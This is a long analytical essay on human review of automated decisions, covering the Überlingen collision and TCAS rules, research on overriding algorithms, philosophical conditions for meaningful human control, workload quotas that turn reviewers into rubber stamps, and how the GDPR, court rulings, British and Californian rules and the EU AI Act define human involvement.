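People may still want to be able to overrule the machine. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimate and another person's, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the estimate unchanged, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

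Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although part of the loss was not statistically significant. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they made smaller changes when they did. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. The option to intervene made people more willing to use the model, but they seldom intervened where it would have helped most.

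### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

Aviation has the clearest rule requiring people to obey a machine. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At cruising height, it alerts the crew to another aircraft about 48 seconds before that moment. About 35 seconds before, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

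On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss air traffic controller was covering two workstations alone, with his main telephone lines out of service, and noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's automated collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the advisory, but the crew kept following the controller, who didn't know about either advisory and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

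The Tupolev crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended, moving them apart. Without any TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below it. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other did not. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows mathematically how this can happen with other recommendations. If an algorithm's designers assume that people will always follow it, even rare departures can lead to far worse results than either the algorithm or the old practice would have produced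 alone.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made explicit that pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over advisories. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller must not interfere until the danger has passed.

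The rule leaves pilots almost no discretion, but it has safeguards that most human review lacks when reviewers are pressured to accept automated decisions. Former naviHealth employees described a target that contrasts with this rule.

| | Collision avoidance | naviHealth's reported length-of-stay target |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep aircraft apart for less than a minute | Decide when a patient no longer needs skilled care |
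| Evidence that the tool works | Tests in simulations and on recorded flights | No published study of its accuracy |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Days |
| Exceptions | The rule states them | Shorter stays had to make up for longer ones |
| Responsibility | A pilot who obeys may leave the height the controller assigned | The company says clinicians make the decisions |

In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers over the accident. They had set working conditions at Skyguide, the company that employed the controller.

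Philosophers have a general argument for this kind of obedience. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing your own opinion with its verdict will make you wrong more often, so you should adopt the verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, finds this too strong, partly because users of a successful system tend to assume that it has already considered everything they know. He would have people defer to a proven system by default, but reconsider in four situations:

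- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system probably didn't take into account.

The Tupolev's crew got conflicting instructions from two authorities and had no time to work out which was more reliable, so a rule has to settle in advance which one to follow in an emergency. A benefits clerk has more time and will more often have her own reason to disagree with the system, such as knowing that a payslip in the file belongs to the claimant's father. A rule that forbids her to act on that reason keeps useful information out of the decision.

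### What average accuracy leaves out

Even if overrides do harm on average, many may be right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants overrode a software tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, their overrides increased profits on products with growing sales, possibly because the software had little past data on them. The company could have gained more by limiting overrides to those products than by banning all overrides.

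A ban on overrides also stops the minority who override well. Suppose ten judges each make 100 overrides. Nine are right 40 times and wrong 60 times, so each adds 20 errors on balance. The tenth is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, so she removes 40. Banning all overrides would prevent 140 errors on balance, but banning only those of the nine weaker judges would prevent 180.

The court would first have to identify the one judge in ten who overrides the algorithm well. Angelova and colleagues found that good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so the court can't identify her by counting overrides. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to rely on. A penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it may deter a careful judge with a reasonable doubt more than a confident judge who is prejudiced.

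Most of this research compares people's free choices with an algorithm's and doesn't test whether pressure would improve people's choices. The closest thing to a direct test is *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, which concludes that public scrutiny before elections didn't help judges use the algorithm more effectively. A court that wants judges to agree with the algorithm more often may not need to penalize them for departing from it, because a recommendation alone can change decisions, as Albright found in Kentucky.

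Poor working conditions may also cause poor overrides. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The video hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant was seldom asked questions, so the judges had little chance to learn information the algorithm lacked. If an employer gives reviewers no time to gather evidence and then cites their bad overrides as a reason to restrict them, it is blaming them for a problem it could fix.

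Researchers can also measure the wrong outcome. Bail suits an algorithm unusually well because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several aims at sentencing, and that algorithms often cover only some of them. A judge who departs from such an algorithm may look inaccurate when she is weighing something it leaves out. Similarly, a benefits office may know how well its score predicts overpayments without knowing how many families couldn't pay their rent after it wrongly suspended their benefits.

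### Automating openly

An institution that believes its reviewers do more harm than good can let the system decide without their approval, say so publicly and take responsibility for the results. Aviation has moved some way in this direction, since the autopilot on some Airbus aircraft can fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres itself.

Suppose the benefits office did the same, telling claimants that software had decided their claims and making a named official responsible for the error rate. Instead of spending most of her eight-hour day reading files that she has little time to reject, the clerk could decide 16 appeals at half an hour each, with full authority to reverse the software's decision. If the software wrongly suspended six payments, nobody could blame her for clicking "accept". The office would have to answer for the errors, so it would have a stronger reason to find out why they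 happened.

Appeals alone would not protect everyone. Few patients appeal when Medicare Advantage insurers refuse to authorise their care, and benefits claimants may be no more likely to do so. The office would also need to check a random sample of decisions and keep paying claimants until it had decided their appeals. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, wants institutions to justify such arrangements before they adopt them.

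Openly automating decisions may also be unpopular. Most participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment thought that a person should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions. An office that announced it had removed the clerk could face protests, which it avoids by keeping her to approve the decisions. But a clerk who can't realistically reject decisions doesn't provide the checking that the protesters would want.

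Some institutions would find it harder to defend pressuring reviewers to agree with a machine, because they could openly let the machine decide instead. If UnitedHealth or the Israeli military argued that reviewers should agree because the machine is more accurate, it would have to explain why it needs reviewers at all. An army that is unwilling to say publicly that software chooses whom it kills can't justify 20-second approvals by citing the software's accuracy.

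An office can automate some decisions and leave others to people. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though the comparison doesn't prove that the division caused the improvement. The benefits office could let the software approve payments, where a mistake costs the office money, and leave every suspension to a clerk with enough time to read the file.

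## What pressure does to meaningful human control as a standard

An office that leaves suspensions to a clerk with time to read each file can fairly claim that a person controls those decisions. If the office then restores her quota, she loses that time but keeps the files, the authority to reject and a working button. Article 36's three requirements of 2013 give the same result in both cases. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since developed more exact conditions for meaningful human control. These account for more of the quota's effect on her, but it remains open to dispute who is in control once the quota is back.

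### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In this theory, developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an action if the process behind it can recognise strong reasons and act on them, and if that process is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to do so. A victim of brainwashing acts on reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to the people, software and rules that together produce a decision, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

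Under the tracking condition, the whole arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Its answers must change when the relevant facts change, so getting them right is not enough. For example, software trained to tell wolves from huskies learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

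The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the condition, and the result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

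Suppose the software makes six errors in a day and the clerk spots them all. She rejects the first four. The fifth is a proposal to suspend payments to a man whose payslips prove he is entitled to them, but she accepts it because she has no time to fill in another form. She would have rejected it if his file had come up at ten in the morning. His payment therefore depends on how many forms she has already filled in, which has nothing to do with his claim. If the software made only three errors that day, all three claimants would keep their payments, but if it made eight, four would lose theirs.

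The office thus fails the tracking condition, at least in part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may need to respond only as reliably as its purpose requires, but they do not set a threshold.

The clerk does better on the tracing condition. She knows that the proposal is wrong, that it will stop a man's income, and that he may blame her. This could satisfy the condition's wording, which mentions what a person understands but not what she can do about it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to do more than identify someone to blame. It should also ensure that there are always people "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, and for the last two claimants the clerk is motivated but hardly capable.

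### Which condition each pressure breaks

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, state the missing requirement more directly. They turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate.
- The people and the software in it have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
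- A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the software does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Under the quota, the clerk answers for forty decisions but can correct only four, so her responsibility no longer matches her ability. Checking only her authority would miss this, because she is allowed to reject all forty. The office's log links every decision to a named clerk, but not to the manager who set the quota.

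The idea of a domain comes from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A benefits office could treat workload as a moral limit and decide that the software should not propose suspensions when a clerk has more than a certain number of claims.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identify four things a person needs to do it. She needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, don't count. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help. She needs self-control, meaning she can decide on any course of action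 open to her and carry it out. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk.

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) lists seven signs of "quasi-automation", or rubber-stamping: the reviewer has little time, is poorly qualified, faces heavy personal liability, gets little support, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, or either lacks enough authority to change the decision or rarely uses it.

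The pressures that reviewers face break different conditions:

| Pressure | What the reviewer loses | Condition of Sterz and colleagues | Sign listed by Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases | Time to find out whether the output is right | Epistemic access | Little time |
| Missing files, as former Cigna doctors described | Evidence | Epistemic access | Missing information |
| Compulsory referral, as at naviHealth | Power to approve | Causal power | Too little authority |
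| A quota combined with a rejection form | The chance to act on what she knows | Self-control | Little time |
| A penalty for errors made against the machine | Freedom to act without fear | Self-control or fitting intentions | Heavy liability |
| A target for agreement | Her interest in disagreeing | Fitting intentions | Adapting to the system |

Penalties are the hardest pressure to match to a condition for meaningful human control. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge jails a defendant with a 20% risk because she fears the consequences of releasing him against the tool's advice. She has the power to release him and understands his risk correctly. One could say that the penalty impairs her self-control, since Sterz and colleagues require a reviewer to be free in her actions "in a relevant sense", or that she lacks fitting intentions, because she is protecting herself.

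The choice matters because Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the penalty impairs the judge's self-control, it at least partly excuses her. If it affects only her intentions, she is fully responsible for jailing him, and the analysis leaves out whoever created the penalty.

Neither answer fits every penalty. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse a person, but a judge who expects an awkward interview is under much less pressure than one who expects to lose her job. It seems better to ask how strong a reason must be for a judge to act on it despite the penalty. The judge in the example still releases defendants whose risk is below 12.5%. The penalty has therefore narrowed but not removed her response to reasons, and it arguably reduces her responsibility without removing it.

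A different weakness of Wagner's list is that it presents each sign as making quasi-automation more likely but gives no cut-off. The clerk's employer could therefore point to the signs that are absent. She is qualified, has the whole file and rejects four proposals in forty (10%), so nobody could say that she hardly ever disagrees.

### Has control moved up to the office?

The discussion so far has counted only the clerk's reasons. The tracking condition requires an arrangement to follow relevant human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that people can have meaningful control over a system that doesn't respond to its operator's reasons, if it responds well enough to those of a designer, a policy-maker or someone else in the chain. Here the arrangement does respond to the office's wish to have its claims decided quickly.

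Changing the quota can even give the clerk more or less control. The next table assumes that the software is wrong in 15% of claims, that the clerk spots every error, and that she needs ten minutes for each file and twenty for each form.

| Daily quota | Time left for forms | Rejections possible | Average errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 120 minutes | 6 | almost none |
| 40 | 80 minutes | 4 | 2 |
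| 44 | 40 minutes | 2 | about 5 |
| 48 | none | 0 | about 7 |

A manager who has never opened a file can thus determine how many wrong suspensions go through.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place competing reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is a near reason, his plan to get home is more distant, and the traffic law is more distant still. Near reasons typically belong to users and distant ones to governments. In their view, a company, a state or a whole society can be in control of a system.

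On this scale, the clerk's wish to keep paying a man whose payslips are in order is a near reason, and the office's wish for 40 decisions a day is a more distant one. There is a respectable case for giving the distant reason priority, because voters choose the government that sets benefits policy but not the clerk. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the dilemma of officials who deal directly with the public. They have to treat everyone equally by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, so any step towards one aim takes them away from the other. A minister who prefers rules to discretion is exercising legitimate control, and a quota may be one of the ways she does it.

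But some reasons on the scale are more distant than the office's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate their idea with a simple rule, under which a system follows a near reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In one of their stories, John, a driver, wants to go straight home past a road accident. His car stops and makes him help, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distant than his plans. Under the same rule, the benefits office should pay the man, because the law entitles him to his payment and is more distant than the quota. The clerk and the legislature both want him paid, and only the quota, which lies between them on the scale, conflicts with that.

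Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an example, and they treat which reasons should take priority as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree. If the legislature had written the quota into law and ranked it above correct payment, the quota would take priority under the rule.

An institution's own reasons can also conflict. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, which was steering itself, drove into a lorry. He intended both to let the car steer and to arrive safely, and the car could not detect that these intentions conflicted. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a car which obeys every touch of the wheel may still be outside meaningful control. A benefits office that wants 40 decisions a day, and also wants to pay people what they are owed, has a similar conflict whenever the software makes more than four errors. Only the clerk can notice this, because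 only she has read the payslips. If she can't act on what she notices, the arrangement responds to neither the office's reasons nor hers.

Whether control has moved up to the managers therefore depends on what they would do if they knew the effect of their quota. If they would lower it after learning that each clerk lets two wrong suspensions through every day, then the suspensions are as contrary to their reasons as to the clerk's, and nobody controls them. If they would keep it, they control the suspensions. Cigna's officials appear to have been in control in this sense, since they estimated the extra denials before they added the nerve test to their list. If managers take a low number of rejections as proof that the software is accurate, they control how fast the office works but not how many wrong suspensions it lets through.

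Control would therefore pass to these managers if somebody showed them the table above and they left the quota at 40, even though nothing would change for the claimants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is in control of an unlawful attack. So an institution that shows it controlled its decisions hasn't defended them, but has only established that it has to answer for them.

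### When the blame stays with the clerk

The organisation may let the clerk answer for them instead. She then becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside, and blaming the clerk similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Wagner gives the example of police officers who search air travellers. Software analyses passenger records and social-media data to pick out possible criminals. Officers are free to ignore its suggestions in theory, but Wagner, relying partly on conversations with people familiar with the work, says they are very unlikely to. The police also use the searches to check how well the software works, so even a search that finds nothing has some value to them. The officer is personally liable for any mistake, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

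Managers are sometimes blamed too, as when four at Skyguide were convicted after the Überlingen collision. But that collision killed 71 people, which gave prosecutors a strong reason to examine the company's working conditions, whereas few people will investigate the quota behind one wrongly suspended payment.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a case that bears on how much blame the clerk deserves. A captain orders a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, and if Jim refuses, all the prisoners will die. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the threat traces back to the captain, who created the choice. A clerk with six errors and time for four forms faces a much milder version of Jim's choice, and the office created it, whichever two claimants she gives up. Unlike Jim, though, she can save everyone if she is willing to miss her target.

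Van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots suggests a limit to the clerk's excuse. Before he starts, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be to blame. Those who design such systems must make checking reasonably easy. By analogy, a clerk who works out in her first week that she can correct only four errors a day should report it. If her manager then keeps the quota, most of the responsibility for the remaining errors passes to him.

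The clerk may not feel responsible in any case. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study measured perceptions, and a drone crash is very different from a benefits decision. If the finding carries over, however, a moral crumple zone is unfair to the clerk and also leaves her and her manager with little motive to prevent the next suspension, because she feels that this one was not her doing and her manager believes that clerks make the decisions.

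Whether anyone satisfies the tracing condition also depends on what the manager understands. A manager who knows he is at fault but blames the clerk does, strictly speaking, satisfy it, because the condition doesn't require him to admit fault. If he sincerely believes that his quota has nothing to do with individual decisions, he doesn't satisfy it, and his office's wrong suspensions are then outside meaningful human control, even if they help the office meet its targets.

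### Repairing the reviewer's conditions

If a pressure breaks an identifiable condition, a deployer can try to restore that condition. The benefits office could reduce the quota from 40 claims to 36, which would give the clerk time to correct nearly all the errors she finds, but the office would then need about 11% more clerks. Cigna could give its doctors the patients' files, and naviHealth did eventually let its front-line staff approve more requests.

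*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* connects the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues with research on what makes a good job. Autonomy and a stimulating task support self-control, mastery of the work supports epistemic access, and a role that feels meaningful goes with real influence over the system. Suitable intentions are harder to design for. Interesting and satisfying work may make them more likely, but it won't stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. A penalty for disagreeing creates such an interest, so the deployer has to remove the penalty.

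Kasneci and Kasneci propose reserving people's attention for the decisions that need it. Software could carry out low-risk actions alone, medium-risk actions would need a person's explicit confirmation with the evidence displayed, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. Reviewers would also have to justify decisions in their own words. Clerks at the benefits office could then spend less time on harmless payments and use that time to check suspensions.

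The main objection is that reviewers fail even under good conditions. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight that policies expect of them. The doctors who classified heart sounds accepted many wrong suggestions even though they had no quota. The benefits office could have the same problem. If the clerk spots only four of the six errors, she already has time to correct every error she finds, so the additional forms that a lower quota allows would not lead to more corrections.

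Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed and cite cases in which operators did identify an automated system's errors. Hotline staff in Allegheny County did so too. An office can test its own reviewers with and without the quota, so it doesn't need to settle the general question. If they hardly do better without the quota, the office should look for better evidence to give them, or doubt whether review can make the system safe.

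### Judging the whole organisation

Improving the clerk's conditions does not require anyone to examine the people who chose the software, the score threshold and the number of staff. According to Adensamer and colleagues, staff who use decision software usually have no say in whether or how their employer uses it, although in many workplaces they retain final responsibility for the decisions. An assessment that examines only the clerk will therefore miss much of the human control over those decisions.

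Adensamer and colleagues draw on a distinction between responsibility, the obligation to perform a task, and accountability, the liability for making sure somebody performs it properly. A manager can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability. On this view, the office may assign the review to the clerk but must still answer for whether she has time to do it.

"Retail bias" comes from individual people's decisions, while "wholesale bias" arises when one mechanism decides for large numbers of people. A quota resembles wholesale bias. One careless clerk harms the people whose files she handles, but if a quota makes each of 100 clerks accept two wrong suspensions a day, 200 people a day lose money because of one management decision.

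Aviation already has a version of this approach. Wagner cites a 2014 EU regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience. The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. It makes people more willing to report problems. In an office that adopted it, a clerk who had run out of time for forms would be more likely to say so.

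One objection is that responsibility may be spread among so many people that nobody has to answer for anything. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible for a result but nobody can establish each member's share. A wide enough view can also make almost any arrangement look controlled. The office could say that its directors approved the quota, its auditors tested the software and its tribunal hears appeals, and conclude that it doesn't matter whether clerks read the files.

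The tracking and tracing conditions together address much of this. Tracing requires at least one individual who understands both the system's effects and their own accountability. An organisation that takes this seriously would name a person responsible for each choice that affects the reviewers, including the quota, the form, the threshold and the staffing, and make sure that person sees the resulting errors. Tracking requires the decision to change when the relevant facts change. If a man's payslips don't affect whether he gets his money, the organisation fails that condition, even if it has oversight committees.

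### Approval before adoption

Green argues that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others demand more, such as Washington State's requirement for "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

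He finds two flaws in these policies. People cannot provide the oversight the policies prescribe, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without correcting them. Governments gain a false sense of security, while vendors and agencies can shift accountability for the harm onto lower-level staff. A rule against solely automated decisions gives the benefits office a reason to keep its clerk but not to lower her quota.

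Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with human oversight. The agency must then publish its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review and approve it.

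This would have caught the clerk's problem before any claimant lost money. An office that planned for 40 claims a day, with six errors and time for only four rejections, could not have shown that its oversight would work and would have had to change the plan. Green would also require an agency to produce evidence that its reviewer is an adequate safeguard, which a blanket rule allows it to assume.

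Approval in advance is weaker against pressure that arrives later. An office might test its clerks with 30 claims a day, win approval with good results, and raise the quota to 44 after a budget cut. The published evidence would then describe working conditions that no longer exist. The agency also writes its own justification, and a public that cares more about fraud than about wrongly suspended payments might approve a harsh system. Green's proposal applies to governments, so it would not cover private companies such as naviHealth and Cigna. An army would resist publishing how it selects targets.

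Approval could cover working conditions as well as the software, so that a higher quota would require a new application. An agency would also have to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch each year. These additions would make the process slower and more expensive, and a regulator would have to do the equivalent for private companies. A hostile public is a more serious problem. The tracking condition doesn't protect against it, because a system can faithfully follow bad reasons, so claimants would still need rights that a majority can't remove.

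Green would still allow a clerk to check suspensions if her office could show that her checks work. He doesn't want governments to abandon oversight and rely on autonomous algorithms, and he doesn't want to ban them from using algorithms.

### Giving up the standard where nobody can meet it

Some decisions come too fast, or in too great a number, for a person to have real control over each one. An institution could then stop claiming meaningful human control over them and automate openly. The claim may do more harm than good if almost anyone can make it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the concept has no universally accepted definition and consider it more a philosophy of control than a specific theory people can act on. A benefits office can use that vagueness to claim meaningful human control when a clerk has merely clicked to approve forty automated decisions.

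Giving up the standard does little harm where the stakes are low, as when an office sorts its incoming post. Liu and Xu, who generally want to keep the standard, would let AI decide alone on routine, low-risk tasks. They require human supervision for moderate risks and a human decision for high ones. *Don't blame me* similarly suggests that a reviewer's limited knowledge and influence may matter less when an organisation uses oversight mainly to improve performance than when it wants to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes.

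The strongest reason to resist an exemption for cases in which the standard "can't be met" is that pressure can be worst where the stakes are highest, as in the reported approval of targets in 20 seconds. An exemption would also give deployers a reason to create such cases. At a quota of 48, the clerk has no time to reject anything. Her office could then argue that human control over suspensions has become impossible and that it should no longer have to provide it.

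An exemption would therefore have to distinguish between limits that the task imposes and limits that the deployer chooses. A missile reaches a ship in seconds whatever the navy does, so the crew can't deliberate about each one and has to rely on its commanders' earlier control. The quota of 48, however, was a choice. A deployer that has chosen a limit can remove it or stop using the system, and while it does neither, it should not be able to cite the limit as an excuse.

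An agency has only partial control over the pressure that a limited budget puts on its reviewers. An agency with funds for 12 reviewers can't hire the 144 it would need to check every case, and it may have no power to raise its own budget. But the legislature can raise it, and the agency decides how many cases the software sends to reviewers. If the agency can't afford to check 8,640 proposed suspensions a day, it can propose only the 720 with the strongest evidence and keep paying everyone else.

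## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The legislature that sets an agency's budget also writes the rules on human review, so it could limit the pressure on reviewers directly. Most laws on automated decisions require only that a person take part. Some also set conditions on the reviewer's knowledge and authority, and a few recent ones cover the reviewer's time, job security or the evidence the reviewer must find. A law that requires only participation does little for the clerk in the benefits office or her claimants, because she already takes part in forty decisions a day but has time to reject only four.

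### The word "solely" in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

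The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole, and the easiest way to use it is to add a nominal human review. If the benefits office let its software suspend payments alone, it would have to fit one of the exceptions and provide safeguards. If it added a clerk who clicked "accept", it could argue that the decision was no longer solely automated and that the article didn't apply.

European data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 with an invented human role or a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes human intervention under the GDPR in the same terms. The clerk has the authority, the competence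 and the file, so she would probably meet these requirements even on a day when she lets two wrong suspensions through.

A human reviewer also makes a system more acceptable to the public. Yurrita and colleagues showed 223 people scenarios in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person and an algorithm together were more capable and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as more capable also tended to find the process fairer. They were judging a description, so they couldn't know how much time a real official would have. A deployer can therefore gain public approval as well as legal cover by adding a reviewer, whatever the reviewer's working conditions.

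### The SCHUFA and Uber rulings

Two rulings in 2023 narrowed the loophole. One concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

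The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Their test is how far the score determines the result, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that bank staff had a quota or feared their manager, which she could hardly know.

Staff may follow a score closely for good reasons, which weakens this test as it does any measure based on agreement. The Court also set no percentage threshold. Polish job counsellors, who changed 0.58% of profiles, seem to have drawn strongly on the computer's result. The clerk, who rejects 10% of proposals, is a harder case. Even if Article 22 applies, the person who later provides the "human intervention" may also have a quota.

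Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers because it suspected them of fraud. The company said that employees in a risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It concluded that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge they had or that they had spoken with the drivers before deciding.

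The appeal court's approach is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records. But the judges asked whether a real assessment had taken place. Uber could satisfy them with better-qualified staff and a phone call to each driver, and still expect the staff to close fifty cases a day.

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain and California

Britain wrote a similar test into legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act has no provision on the reviewer's time or targets. A minister can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could set minimum working conditions for reviewers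 or allow very little involvement to qualify.

The Act also relaxed the earlier restrictions. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions as long as it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Critics can reasonably object that this permits more automation, but it also gives organisations less reason to use nominal review, because they now face fewer legal restrictions if they automate openly.

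In its guidance, the ICO goes further than the Act by expecting organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Few other official texts address workload. However, guidance has less legal force than an Act, and "manageable" is open to wide interpretation.

California's privacy regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more exactly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover technology a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

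A lender that copied the benefits office's arrangement could pass the California test. Its clerk would understand the score, spend ten minutes reading each file and be free to reject any proposal. In the two cases a day where she ran out of time for the rejection form, she would have finished her analysis, but the proposal would stand whatever she had concluded. The test would rule out Cigna's reported practice of denying claims in batches of 50 in ten seconds, but it wouldn't cover pressure that begins after the reviewer has read the file.

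### Competence and authority in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so both articles would cover the clerk's software. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

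The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July and postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

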